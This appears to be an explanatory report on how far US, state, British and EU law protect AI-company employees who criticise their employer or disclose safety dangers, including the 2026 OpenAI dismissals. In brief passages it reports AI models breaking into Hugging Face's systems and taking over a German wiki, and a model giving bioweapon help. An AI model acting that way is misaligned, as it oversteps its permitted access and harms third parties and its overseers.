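The NLRB applied the same rule in *Prime Communications, LP* (2026), a case about a Texas phone retailer. Spencer Smith, a financial analyst there, signed a severance agreement in November 2019 in return for $5,000. It banned negative remarks about the company and stated that the ban was "intended to be as broad as possible". The ban also covered published information about Prime "whether true or untrue", and another clause barred Smith from revealing that the agreement existed. Two of his former colleagues had signed agreements that required them to pay $5,000 for each breach and barred them from voluntarily helping any government agency against Prime.

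Smith filed his complaint in January 2023, more than three years after signing. The judge still ruled in his favour, finding that a company breaks the law by keeping such an agreement in force, as well as by offering it, because the wording deters people just as much years later. In April 2026 the board unanimously upheld the decision. It ordered Prime to rescind the unlawful wording and to tell everyone who had signed, in writing, that it would not enforce that wording. The case suggests that someone who signed a lifetime clause several years ago may still be able to challenge it.

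A company that promises not to enforce a clause needs to tell former employees directly that they are free to speak. Prime had assured a regional office of the board that the clauses in Smith's agreement were "no longer in effect", and it repeated this in a legal filing that Smith received, but the judge said that this was not individual notice to him. The judge's reasoning would apply equally well to Google's assurance, although American labour law doesn't govern Google's British contracts.

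### Why the Act does not help the research manager

The ruling covers staff with or without a union but generally not supervisors, as the law firm Constangy explains in *No-disparagement, confidentiality provisions in separation agreements violate Section 7, NLRB says*. Under the Act, a supervisor is someone who can use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other staff, or to recommend such decisions effectively. The research manager hired people and assigned their work, so the Act almost certainly does not protect the manager.

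A job title doesn't determine whether someone is a supervisor. A "technical lead" who only reviews other people's code may well be an employee under the Act, even on a very high salary. But excluding supervisors leaves a serious gap at an AI developer, because the people who know why the company released a model early are often senior enough to count as supervisors. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help set company policy, even if they supervise nobody.

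Suppose instead that one of the manager's engineers wanted to call the release reckless. The Act covers the engineer, but it protects speech about work, which usually doesn't include the quality of a product. In 1949, during a contract dispute, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The station fired the technicians, and in 1953 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect them.

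The engineer would have a stronger case if the criticism concerned the team's own work. In 2007 the board protected a nurse who had publicly criticised patient care at Valley Hospital in Nevada, because the complaint was about staffing levels. Similarly, an engineer could say that the release was unsafe because managers had halved the testing team and made the rest work through the night.

The engineer might also benefit because the board looks at a clause's wording as a whole, so it can find the clause too broad even if the statement someone wants to make isn't protected. If the board then orders the company to rescind the clause and doesn't leave a narrower version in place, the engineer can call the release reckless without breaking any promise. This would take a formal complaint and probably years. Smith waited more than three years from his complaint to the board's decision.

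### Is the board's rule likely to last?

The courts have never firmly supported the rule. In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the board's order against the hospital without deciding whether the new rule was right. It relied on the board's previous test, from 2020, under which a company could offer broad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses unless the circumstances were likely to interfere with employees' rights. The hospital failed even this test because it had laid people off and offered them the agreements without consulting their union.

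The court also gave reasons to doubt the board's rule. It said the hospital's arguments raised the question of whether the board could judge an agreement on its wording alone, under a law mainly concerned with unions and collective bargaining. It added that courts no longer have to defer to the board's reading of the Act. But the court left these questions open, so the rule remained binding within the board's system, as the law firm Fredrikson pointed out.

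The office of the board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, used to support the rule and now wants to end it. In March 2023 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel, issued guidance on how widely the rule applied. The acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew this guidance and 14 other memos on February 14, 2025, according to McNees' *NLRB 2025 Year End Review*. Cowen cited a backlog of cases, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). The guidance had never been binding, as Gibson Dunn (2023) noted when Abruzzo issued it, so withdrawing it indicated the prosecutor's priorities but did not change the board's decision.

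The current general counsel has gone further. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026) told regional offices that she was asking the board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a case called Valley Radiology, and that they should keep prosecuting cases under existing law in the meantime. The law firm Axley's *Will the New NLRB Sever from Severance Agreement Precedents on Gag Clauses?* says that Valley Radiology concerns a North Carolina radiology practice's severance agreement with a physician, and that the board decided it in March 2026. The March decision was more likely a judge's, since Carey was still citing her brief to the board in August.

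By tradition, the board overturns important precedents only with three votes. Until the summer of 2026 it had only two Republican members, who both applied the rule in Smith's case but said they were open to reconsidering it. On August 7 the Senate confirmed a third, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), which expects the new majority to revisit the standards for severance agreements. The first precedent the new majority reversed concerned how much leeway workers have to lose their temper on picket lines, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

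The decisions on Carey's list stay binding until the board overrules them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026), and there is no public sign that it has overruled this one. But the rule may not last. The board usually applies a new standard to pending cases, so an engineer who files a complaint today could win under the current rule or lose under its replacement, depending on when the board decides the case.

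### Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the laws on what companies tell their investors. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits "any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of those laws. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report counts as impeding it. The rule has no exception for supervisors, so it covers the research manager.

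The words "no person" also cover companies that have never sold shares to the public. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. The agreements let former employees report to government agencies but made them give up any whistleblower award, which is a share of the fines, paid by the SEC to people whose information leads to a successful case. The SEC reasoned that removing the award also impedes reports. The SEC also doesn't have to show that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality form without any evidence that the form had done so.

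In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. No penalty against OpenAI appears to have become public.

The rule would matter to the manager if the company had told investors that it always completed its safety tests. That statement could be misleading, and the manager could report it to the SEC whatever the separation agreement said. But the rule protects only the report, so the company could still sue if the manager posted the same letter online. A fine goes to the government, although the SEC often gets companies to correct their agreements and contact the people who signed them.

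### Two narrower federal laws

The Speak Out Act of December 2022 stops courts from enforcing some non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses in disputes over sexual harassment or sexual assault. It applies only to clauses that the person agreed to "before the dispute arises". (It is separate from the 2022 arbitration law that Sarah Wynn-Williams relies on in her case against Meta.)

The Act covers only promises made before a dispute arises. If an employee promises on joining never to criticise the company, and a manager later harasses them, the Act lets them talk about the harassment to anyone. It does not apply if they complain first and then make the same promise in a settlement. The Act is therefore more useful against clauses in hiring contracts than against most settlements, and it does not protect statements about the release of an AI model.

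The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 protects people aged 40 or over who sign away the right to sue for age discrimination. The company must advise them in writing to consult a lawyer and give them at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 days if it makes the offer to a group. They can cancel the agreement within seven days of signing. The company must also give them something of value that it did not already owe them.

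OpenAI's old exit papers offered no new payment and sometimes gave people only seven days to sign, so they would probably not have met these conditions. A 44-year-old who signed them could probably still have sued for age discrimination. However, failing to meet the conditions invalidates only the release of age claims, so the promise not to disparage the company might survive. The law mainly gives the manager time to find a lawyer and negotiate before signing.

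### California's Silenced No More Act

Many of the state laws were a response to employers who had used confidential settlements to hide sexual harassment. The California law firm Farella Braun + Martel writes in *Employers Should Review Common Severance Agreement Terms Due to New NLRB Decision* that the limits states and the federal government began to place on these clauses mostly concerned sexual harassment claims.

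Since January 2022, California's Silenced No More Act (SB 331) has barred companies from using a separation agreement to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. Managers and their staff can disclose such acts to anyone, including a journalist. The law also limits the non-disparagement promises that a company can demand as a condition of employment or in return for a raise or bonus.

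If a non-disparagement clause could restrict what someone says about workplace conditions, the agreement must include a notice close to the law's own wording. The notice says that the person remains free to discuss unlawful acts, including "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". The company must also tell the person of their right to consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. They may sign sooner, but the company can't pressure them to do so by threatening to withdraw the offer.

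Companies can still keep the severance amount secret, and they can protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. The law treats negotiated settlements of existing complaints differently from ordinary separation agreements. For those settlements, another California statute protects the right to disclose the facts of harassment, discrimination and retaliation claims filed in court or with an agency.

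None of this directly protects the manager's statement. The release was lawful, and the manager doesn't believe it was illegal. A company that included the notice could therefore argue that the manager remained free to report crimes and had agreed only not to call its lawful decisions reckless.

The manager's best hope may be a drafting mistake. A broad non-disparagement clause without the required notice breaks the Act's rules, and the Act makes provisions that break them unenforceable. The manager could therefore argue that the whole clause fails, including the part that covers criticism of lawful conduct. But a court might still enforce the clause against everything except disclosures of unlawful acts, so relying on this argument without legal advice would be risky. It is still worth checking whether the notice is missing, especially if the agreement is based on a template from another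 state.

### How four other states compare

Different rules would apply if one of the manager's colleagues worked in Seattle or New York. The table shows the main rules. Under them, companies can usually still protect trade secrets and keep the amount of a settlement confidential.

| State | Whom the law covers | Subjects it frees | Who may hear | What happens to an offending clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
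| Washington | Current, former and prospective employees, and contractors | Conduct they reasonably believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, a wage violation or sexual assault, or that violates a "clear mandate of public policy" | Anyone | It is void, and the company can owe $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is more, plus legal fees |
| New York | Employees, applicants and contractors | Facts about discrimination, harassment and retaliation | Anyone, unless the person chose confidentiality in a settlement; clauses about future claims need only exempt officials and lawyers | It is void, and some penalties for speaking also cancel the person's release of claims |
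| Illinois | Employees, applicants and contractors | Alleged breaches of employment law | Anyone, unless the person chose confidentiality in a settlement or termination agreement | It is void, and a person who successfully challenges it can recover legal fees |
| New Jersey | Current and former employees | Details of discrimination, retaliation and harassment claims | Anyone | The company can't enforce it; if the employee speaks publicly and identifies the company, the company is no longer bound either |

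Washington's law is probably the strictest for employers, because a company can break it just by asking someone to sign an unlawful clause. It also cancels such clauses in older hiring contracts, though not in older settlements. Microsoft's 2022 promise to departing workers covers nearly the same subjects as this law, which took effect the same month, so the promise was less generous in Microsoft's home state than it may have looked elsewhere.

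New York gives more weight to the wishes of the person who complained, because someone who has been harassed may want privacy as much as the company does. Since November 2023, if a harassment settlement requires the person to pay a fixed sum or return the settlement money for breaking a confidentiality promise, the company also loses the release of claims it paid for. A term like the $50,000-per-breach penalty in Wynn-Williams's agreement would be very risky for the company in such a settlement.

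Illinois allows confidentiality in a separation agreement if the employee wants it and gets something in return. The employee must have 21 days to consider the agreement and seven days to withdraw. The law previously concentrated on discrimination, harassment and retaliation, but for agreements made since January 2026 it covers breaches of employment law in general. It also protects employees who act together over problems at work.

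New Jersey's statute refers to clauses that conceal the details of a claim but does not mention disparagement. In 2024, the state's Supreme Court held that a clause can't stop someone from discussing the details of a discrimination claim, even if the agreement calls it a non-disparagement clause. Christine Savage, a police sergeant, brought the case. She had settled a sex discrimination claim against her employer and promised not to disparage it, and then criticised the police department in a television interview.

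Savage could criticise her employer on television after settling with it because her complaint was about discrimination. If the research manager had worked in New Jersey and said on the same programme that the company had released a model recklessly, New Jersey's statute would not have applied. New York's law wouldn't have helped either, because nobody had discriminated against, harassed or retaliated against the manager.

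### How far can the broader wording reach?

Some of these laws may protect more criticism than their usual examples suggest. California's protects people who have "reasonable cause" to believe that conduct is unlawful, even if they are wrong. Suppose the company's website said it tested every model for six weeks, but the manager knew it had tested this one for only two. The manager might reasonably believe that the company had misled its customers, which could break consumer-protection law. They could then disclose the facts behind that belief, even if a court later decided the website was not misleading.

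The company could reply that the law protects only speech about acts "in the workplace", and that misleading customers happens outside it. The outcome would probably depend on how broadly a court read the phrase. A broad reading has some support, since the managers decided to shorten the test at work and the law's definition includes "any other conduct" that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. Still, a former employee would take a real risk by relying on that reading before a court had adopted it.

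The public policy wording in Washington's law raises a similar question. Courts there have long used the idea of a "clear mandate of public policy" to decide whether a firing was wrongful, and they look for the mandate in sources such as statutes and earlier court decisions. A manager in Seattle could argue that releasing a dangerous product violates a public policy of protecting people from harm, even if no statute specifically forbids the release. This argument would be stronger if the model helped people do something the state already tries to prevent, such as making weapons, and weaker if the manager objected only that two weeks of testing was too little.

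Section 232.5 of the California Labor Code also forbids employers to make employees sign away their right to disclose working conditions, and it does not exclude supervisors. Someone who describes impossible deadlines, staff cuts or punishment for raising concerns is talking about working conditions, even if the description mostly reveals something about the model's safety. But the company could argue that it never made a departing manager sign anything, because the manager was free to refuse the severance.

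These arguments are stronger for some statements than for others. "We had two weeks to do six weeks of testing, and my boss threatened to fire anyone who complained" describes working conditions and perhaps unlawful retaliation. "The release was reckless" is a judgement about a product, and it is what the manager most wants to say. A lawyer could help the manager lead with the protected facts and let readers draw the conclusion. That might convey most of the warning. Confidential details would still need separate protection, such as the immunity for reporting trade secrets or the new AI whistleblower laws.

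The manager also gets less protection by being fair to the company. Someone who reasonably but mistakenly thinks the release was illegal can often say so in California, while someone who correctly calls it legal but dangerous may be breaching their contract. Companies may waive that contractual promise, but the law rarely requires them to.

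## When may someone reveal an AI developer's secrets to report a danger?

In the United States, people who reveal an AI developer's secrets have the strongest legal protection when they report a suspected violation of law, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer. California also protects some reports of catastrophic dangers when no law has been broken, but only if certain employees make them. No American law seems to give AI staff a general right to take a company's secrets to a newspaper or an outside testing group.

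Withdrawing a non-disparagement clause doesn't change any of this. OpenAI released most of its former staff from theirs in 2024 but kept its confidentiality terms, and xAI's confidentiality agreement continues after employment ends. Trade secret law also applies after someone leaves, whatever happens to their contract.

Take the research manager in California again, but suppose that no newspaper has reported the shortened safety test. The manager also has unpublished results showing that the model gave testers useful help with making a biological weapon, and knows that the company released the model anyway. If the company withdrew its non-disparagement clause, the manager could call its published safety policy weak, but that would convey very little of the danger.

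### What can be a trade secret at an AI developer?

The clearest example of an AI developer's trade secrets is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Training methods usually qualify too, if the company guards them. Unreleased results can qualify if a competitor could learn from them. These include failures, because a competitor who knows that an expensive experiment didn't work can avoid repeating it.

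Evidence of a safety failure is harder to classify. A full record of the manager's test might include the questions that got past the model's safeguards and details of how the company trained it, and a competitor could use some of that. The fact that the model failed and the company released it is mainly embarrassing. If a company could call that fact a trade secret because competitors would use it to win customers, almost any bad news would qualify.

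California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI, makes a similar distinction. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers may redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The legislature evidently thought a company could usually publish the outcome of a safety assessment without giving away its technology.

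The confidentiality clause covers the manager's evidence even if it is not a trade secret. Whether it is one mostly affects the penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, a person who steals or reveals a trade secret can go to prison for up to ten years, or 15 if they mean to benefit a foreign government. The ten-year offence requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, so it probably doesn't apply to a person who only wants to warn the public. A lawsuit for damages or an injunction is a greater risk for that person.

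### The federal immunity for confidential reports

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects some people who reveal trade secrets to report wrongdoing. Under section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code, a person is immune from criminal and civil trade secret liability if they disclose the secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation can use the secret in that case on similar terms.

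The immunity protects any individual, including former staff and supervisors. They only have to suspect a violation, so they don't lose the immunity just because the company turns out to have acted legally. The manager could give the test results to a lawyer, who could then take them to the state attorney general. The immunity would not cover emailing the file to a journalist, even if the manager did so for the same reason.

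Companies must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that covers confidential information, or refer to a policy document that explains how to report violations. A company that doesn't do this can't recover legal fees or exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, from the person it failed to tell. The requirement applies to contracts signed or updated since May 11, 2016. The immunity doesn't depend on the notice, so someone whose old NDA doesn't mention it still has it.

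The largest gap is that the immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no violation of law. It also protects only against trade secret claims. The company could still sue for breach of the confidentiality clause, and it could fire a current employee unless another law prevented it. A court might well refuse to enforce a contract against an honest report of lawbreaking, but the person would need a legal basis other than the immunity, such as the SEC's rule on reports of securities violations. The immunity also doesn't excuse someone who breaks into a computer system to get the evidence.

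### What does California's SB 53 add?

SB 53's whistleblower rules, in force since January 2026, cover some dangers even when no law has been broken. They apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against an employee who reports them.

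A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions published by FindLaw. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and the theft of model weights that leads to harm. The definition clearly covers someone who tests models for dangerous abilities. It does not cover a salesperson who overhears the testers talking, and it might not cover an engineer who trains models without assessing their risks.

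Unlike the National Labor Relations Act, SB 53 does not exclude supervisors, so it would probably cover the research manager while they worked there. It does not cover contractors. Legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

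The manager's results fit this fairly well, because a biological attack could easily kill more than 50 people. But suppose another employee had evidence that a chatbot had encouraged 200 users to harm themselves. Even if all 200 had died, these would be separate incidents, and none would involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape. The employee would need another ground for the report.

A covered employee may also report that the company has broken SB 53's other rules, whether or not anyone is in danger. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz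 and Koch, 2026) describes SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic, but this leaves out the second ground, which may turn out to be more useful.

If the company's framework promised six weeks of testing for biological risks and the company stopped after two, the manager could report a suspected violation of law, and the federal immunity would then also apply. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is hard to break.

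### Who may hear the report, and does the law cover former staff?

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general and to federal authorities. It also protects reports inside the company to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or outside testing groups as recipients. Employees outside the safety team can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, when they report suspected violations.

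Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it.

Employees who sue for retaliation have to show that their report probably contributed to how the company treated them. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether its conduct would frighten other staff.

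SB 53 does not mention former employees. Someone leaving today has a reasonable argument that the law limits their separation agreement, because they are usually still an employee when the company offers it. If the agreement prevents them from reporting a catastrophic danger, the company may have broken the law by asking them to sign. The argument is weaker for someone who left in 2024 and wants to speak now. No court appears to have decided either case, so former staff can rely on the federal immunity with more confidence, as long as they suspect a violation.

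The two laws also differ when no violation is involved. Suppose the manager, while still employed, tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger that seems legal, and includes a trade secret. SB 53 stops the company from using a contract to prevent the report, but the federal immunity requires a suspected violation, so the company might still bring a federal trade secret claim. A judge would probably be reluctant to punish a report that California protects, but the outcome is unclear. A careful lawyer would first look for a possible violation, and leave out technical details that the officials didn't need.

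### New York's law and the federal bill

Most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. It applies to former employees and independent contractors, and covers reports to supervisors and public bodies. It would therefore suit many AI workers better than SB 53 if they worked in New York.

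New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI models, does not appear to add whistleblower protections. It may still help whistleblowers indirectly by giving developers new legal duties. An employee can then report a suspected violation of law instead of having to prove a danger.

Congress has been considering broader protection since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill explicitly covers former employees and contractors. It would protect them when they report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect reports that a company has failed "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

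Whistleblowers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or managers at their company, and no contract could waive their rights. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Someone who lost their job could get it back, with double their lost pay.

In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee reported that 22 groups had written in support of the bill. A July 2026 copy of PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed the bill as in committee.

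Its best chance may be the annual defence bill. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed amending that bill to add nearly identical protections. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment.

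Another proposal could weaken state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The draft appears to be the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. If it also suspended the protections in SB 53, AI staff in California would be worse off unless the federal ones were at least as strong.

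The Grassley bill also has gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support it but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", because a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could also cite almost any response as a defence. They also note that the bill leaves out violations of state AI laws, so it would not cover someone who reported only a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

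The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If a former employee revealed a trade secret while telling Congress about a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could rule it out by extending the trade secret immunity to the reports the bill covers.

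### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety staff?

In October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. A spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). An unnamed source told Bloomberg that they had allegedly given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI did not name the group.

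OpenAI also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, and that safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they give a separate account for each of them:

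- Korbak was the technical contact for the testing group METR while it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter describes the investigation as without precedent, with OpenAI developing its policies "in real time", and maintains that Korbak made every effort to follow them.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can check a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, checked with his managers, and understood that senior people supported the work.
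- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They argue that the article damaged their work on limiting such designs. They also say nobody at OpenAI asked them about a board-level memo that, according to rumours, someone had shared.

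These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Balesni accepts that he shared material with outsiders, so the dispute in his case is about whether he had permission and whether he removed enough from it. Informal support from senior staff might not satisfy a written policy, but he could honestly have thought that it did. Wang's account is about an email she read, and she mentions no outside group, so the reported allegation may not describe her case.

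The letter is detailed and signed, but its signatories have an obvious interest in how others see their conduct. OpenAI's statements are too general to test, and neither side seems to have published the materials in question.

### Would any whistleblower law protect them?

Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, was more doubtful. He said that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes both and concludes that the three people fired probably wouldn't qualify for protection, based on what was then known.

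That seems right for the alleged sharing with a testing group. The federal immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers, and wouldn't prevent a dismissal even if it applied. It allows someone to reach an official "indirectly", but none of the three claims to have used a testing group to pass information to the government. SB 53 probably covers the three as employees, given their work, but not disclosures to a testing group. The Grassley bill wouldn't have protected such sharing either.

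The fired OpenAI employees might have a stronger claim based on what they said inside the company. They allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this.

Suppose Balesni had warned an executive that a planned model posed a specific catastrophic danger, and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for sharing the materials. If he had only argued in general terms for keeping models monitorable, he might not have made a protected report. There is no public sign that any of them has brought such a claim.

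Their main defence is that the company consented, so it does not depend on whistleblower law. The letter describes the contact with outsiders as part of their jobs, and a person who shares a secret with the owner's consent hasn't misused it. But relying on consent is risky when the rules are unclear, because the company can later decide that an employee went too far.

In 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over alleged leaks. He later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. SB 53 would probably not have protected that disclosure.

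### When is secrecy justified?

Some secrets are dangerous for anyone to reveal. If someone leaks a model's weights, others can copy them indefinitely and remove the safeguards, and no court order can recover every copy. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and publishing the details before there was a fix would have given attackers a working method. Publishing the questions that got biological-weapons advice out of the manager's model would be dangerous for the same reason.

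Leaks can also make companies less willing to share information with their own safety staff. If OpenAI responds to the dismissals by letting fewer people see sensitive results, fewer people will be able to notice a problem. But firing staff for contact with outside experts can have a similar effect, because those who remain may stop asking for help. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have already become afraid to speak.

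However, companies have an interest in keeping their failures quiet. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company reportedly knew for months but did not disclose it until independent researchers did, according to Nolan. Telling a regulator doesn't always help, since it may have no power over conduct that is dangerous but legal. The public and legislators may need to know about such conduct to decide whether to change the law.

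The arguments for secrecy apply mostly to technical details, and the arguments for disclosure mostly to outcomes and decisions. The manager can say that the model failed a biological-weapons test and that the company released it anyway, without revealing the weights or the test questions. But malicious users would then know which model to try. It would be safer to tell an official first and give the company time to fix the model before going public, unless the official does nothing.

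### Regulators, evaluators and the press

| Recipient | Protection for the person reporting | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and prosecutors | Best for suspected violations; SB 53 adds catastrophic dangers | Can demand more evidence from the company | May not act, and the public may never hear of the report |
| Outside evaluators | None that clearly applies, unless the company consents | Can judge technical evidence | Usually depend on the company for access |
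| The press | None that clearly applies to secrets | Can reach legislators and the public | Nobody can take back what it publishes |

Reporting to regulators is the safest choice legally, and California's SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Beginning in January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports, but until then outsiders can't tell how many people have used the new protection.

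It is also unclear how well officials will handle these reports. In early October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. This is a good sign that his office is willing to investigate AI developers. But several of those incidents were already public, so the subpoena is weak evidence of what the office would do with a private warning that only one employee could explain.

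Evaluators such as METR probably understand the evidence best. They can tell an employee whether a worrying result is a real danger or a flaw in the test, which could prevent a false alarm or a disaster. But they can't stop a release, and a developer can end their access. Their staff also lack protection. Gitau and colleagues point out that they are usually neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so the Grassley bill wouldn't cover them if they reported a danger.

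Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. This view is reasonable because any organisation can call itself a safety group, and some may have poor security or links to a competitor. A narrower rule could protect disclosures to evaluators that already have a written confidentiality agreement with the developer and access to the model in question. The employee would then be sharing the information with people the company had already trusted with similar information.

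The press has the strongest record of forcing changes at AI developers, including the end of OpenAI's old exit terms. But those terms contained nothing that could help an attacker. For technical secrets, Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting public disclosure only if reporting elsewhere has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The European Union already has a similar rule. Such a rule would let the manager go to a newspaper if the attorney general ignored the report, though the manager could find it hard to judge how long to wait while people are already using the model.

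Companies could avoid some of these disputes without a new law. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep the promise Sam Altman made publicly on September 12 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with ongoing, employee-like access. That access would let evaluators see more for themselves, but a researcher who wants to show them something else would still need to know whom to ask and what to do if permission is refused.

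## What protects former staff in Britain and the European Union?

Former AI staff in Britain can report a danger even if the developer has broken no law, and they can sometimes take the report to a newspaper. No contract can remove that right. But the law protects reports of danger or wrongdoing, not criticism in general, so a lifetime non-disparagement clause can still restrict someone who simply thinks the company behaved badly. The European Union protects reports on fewer subjects but gives the people who make them broader protection from lawsuits.

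### What counts as a protected disclosure in Britain?

The main British law is the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Parliament added its whistleblowing rules in 1998, after scandals and disasters in which staff had often known of serious problems but were afraid to speak out, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

A report must first be a "qualifying disclosure". It has to contain information, and the person making it must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed problems. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, environmental damage, sexual harassment, danger to "the health or safety of any individual", and the deliberate concealment of any of the others.

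Suppose a researcher who has left a developer's London office believes that a model gave testers useful help with making a biological weapon, and that managers released it anyway. To be protected, the researcher doesn't have to show that the release was illegal or that more than 50 people could die, as they might under California's SB 53. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable.

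The word "endangered" in the Act should also help former staff who warn of unlikely disasters. A model could endanger people even if the chance that someone will build the weapon is small, just as a driver who runs a red light endangers pedestrians even if a collision is unlikely. I know of no case that applies this wording to an AI model.

The researcher can instead rely on a breach of any country's law. Someone in London could therefore report that an American developer had ignored the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

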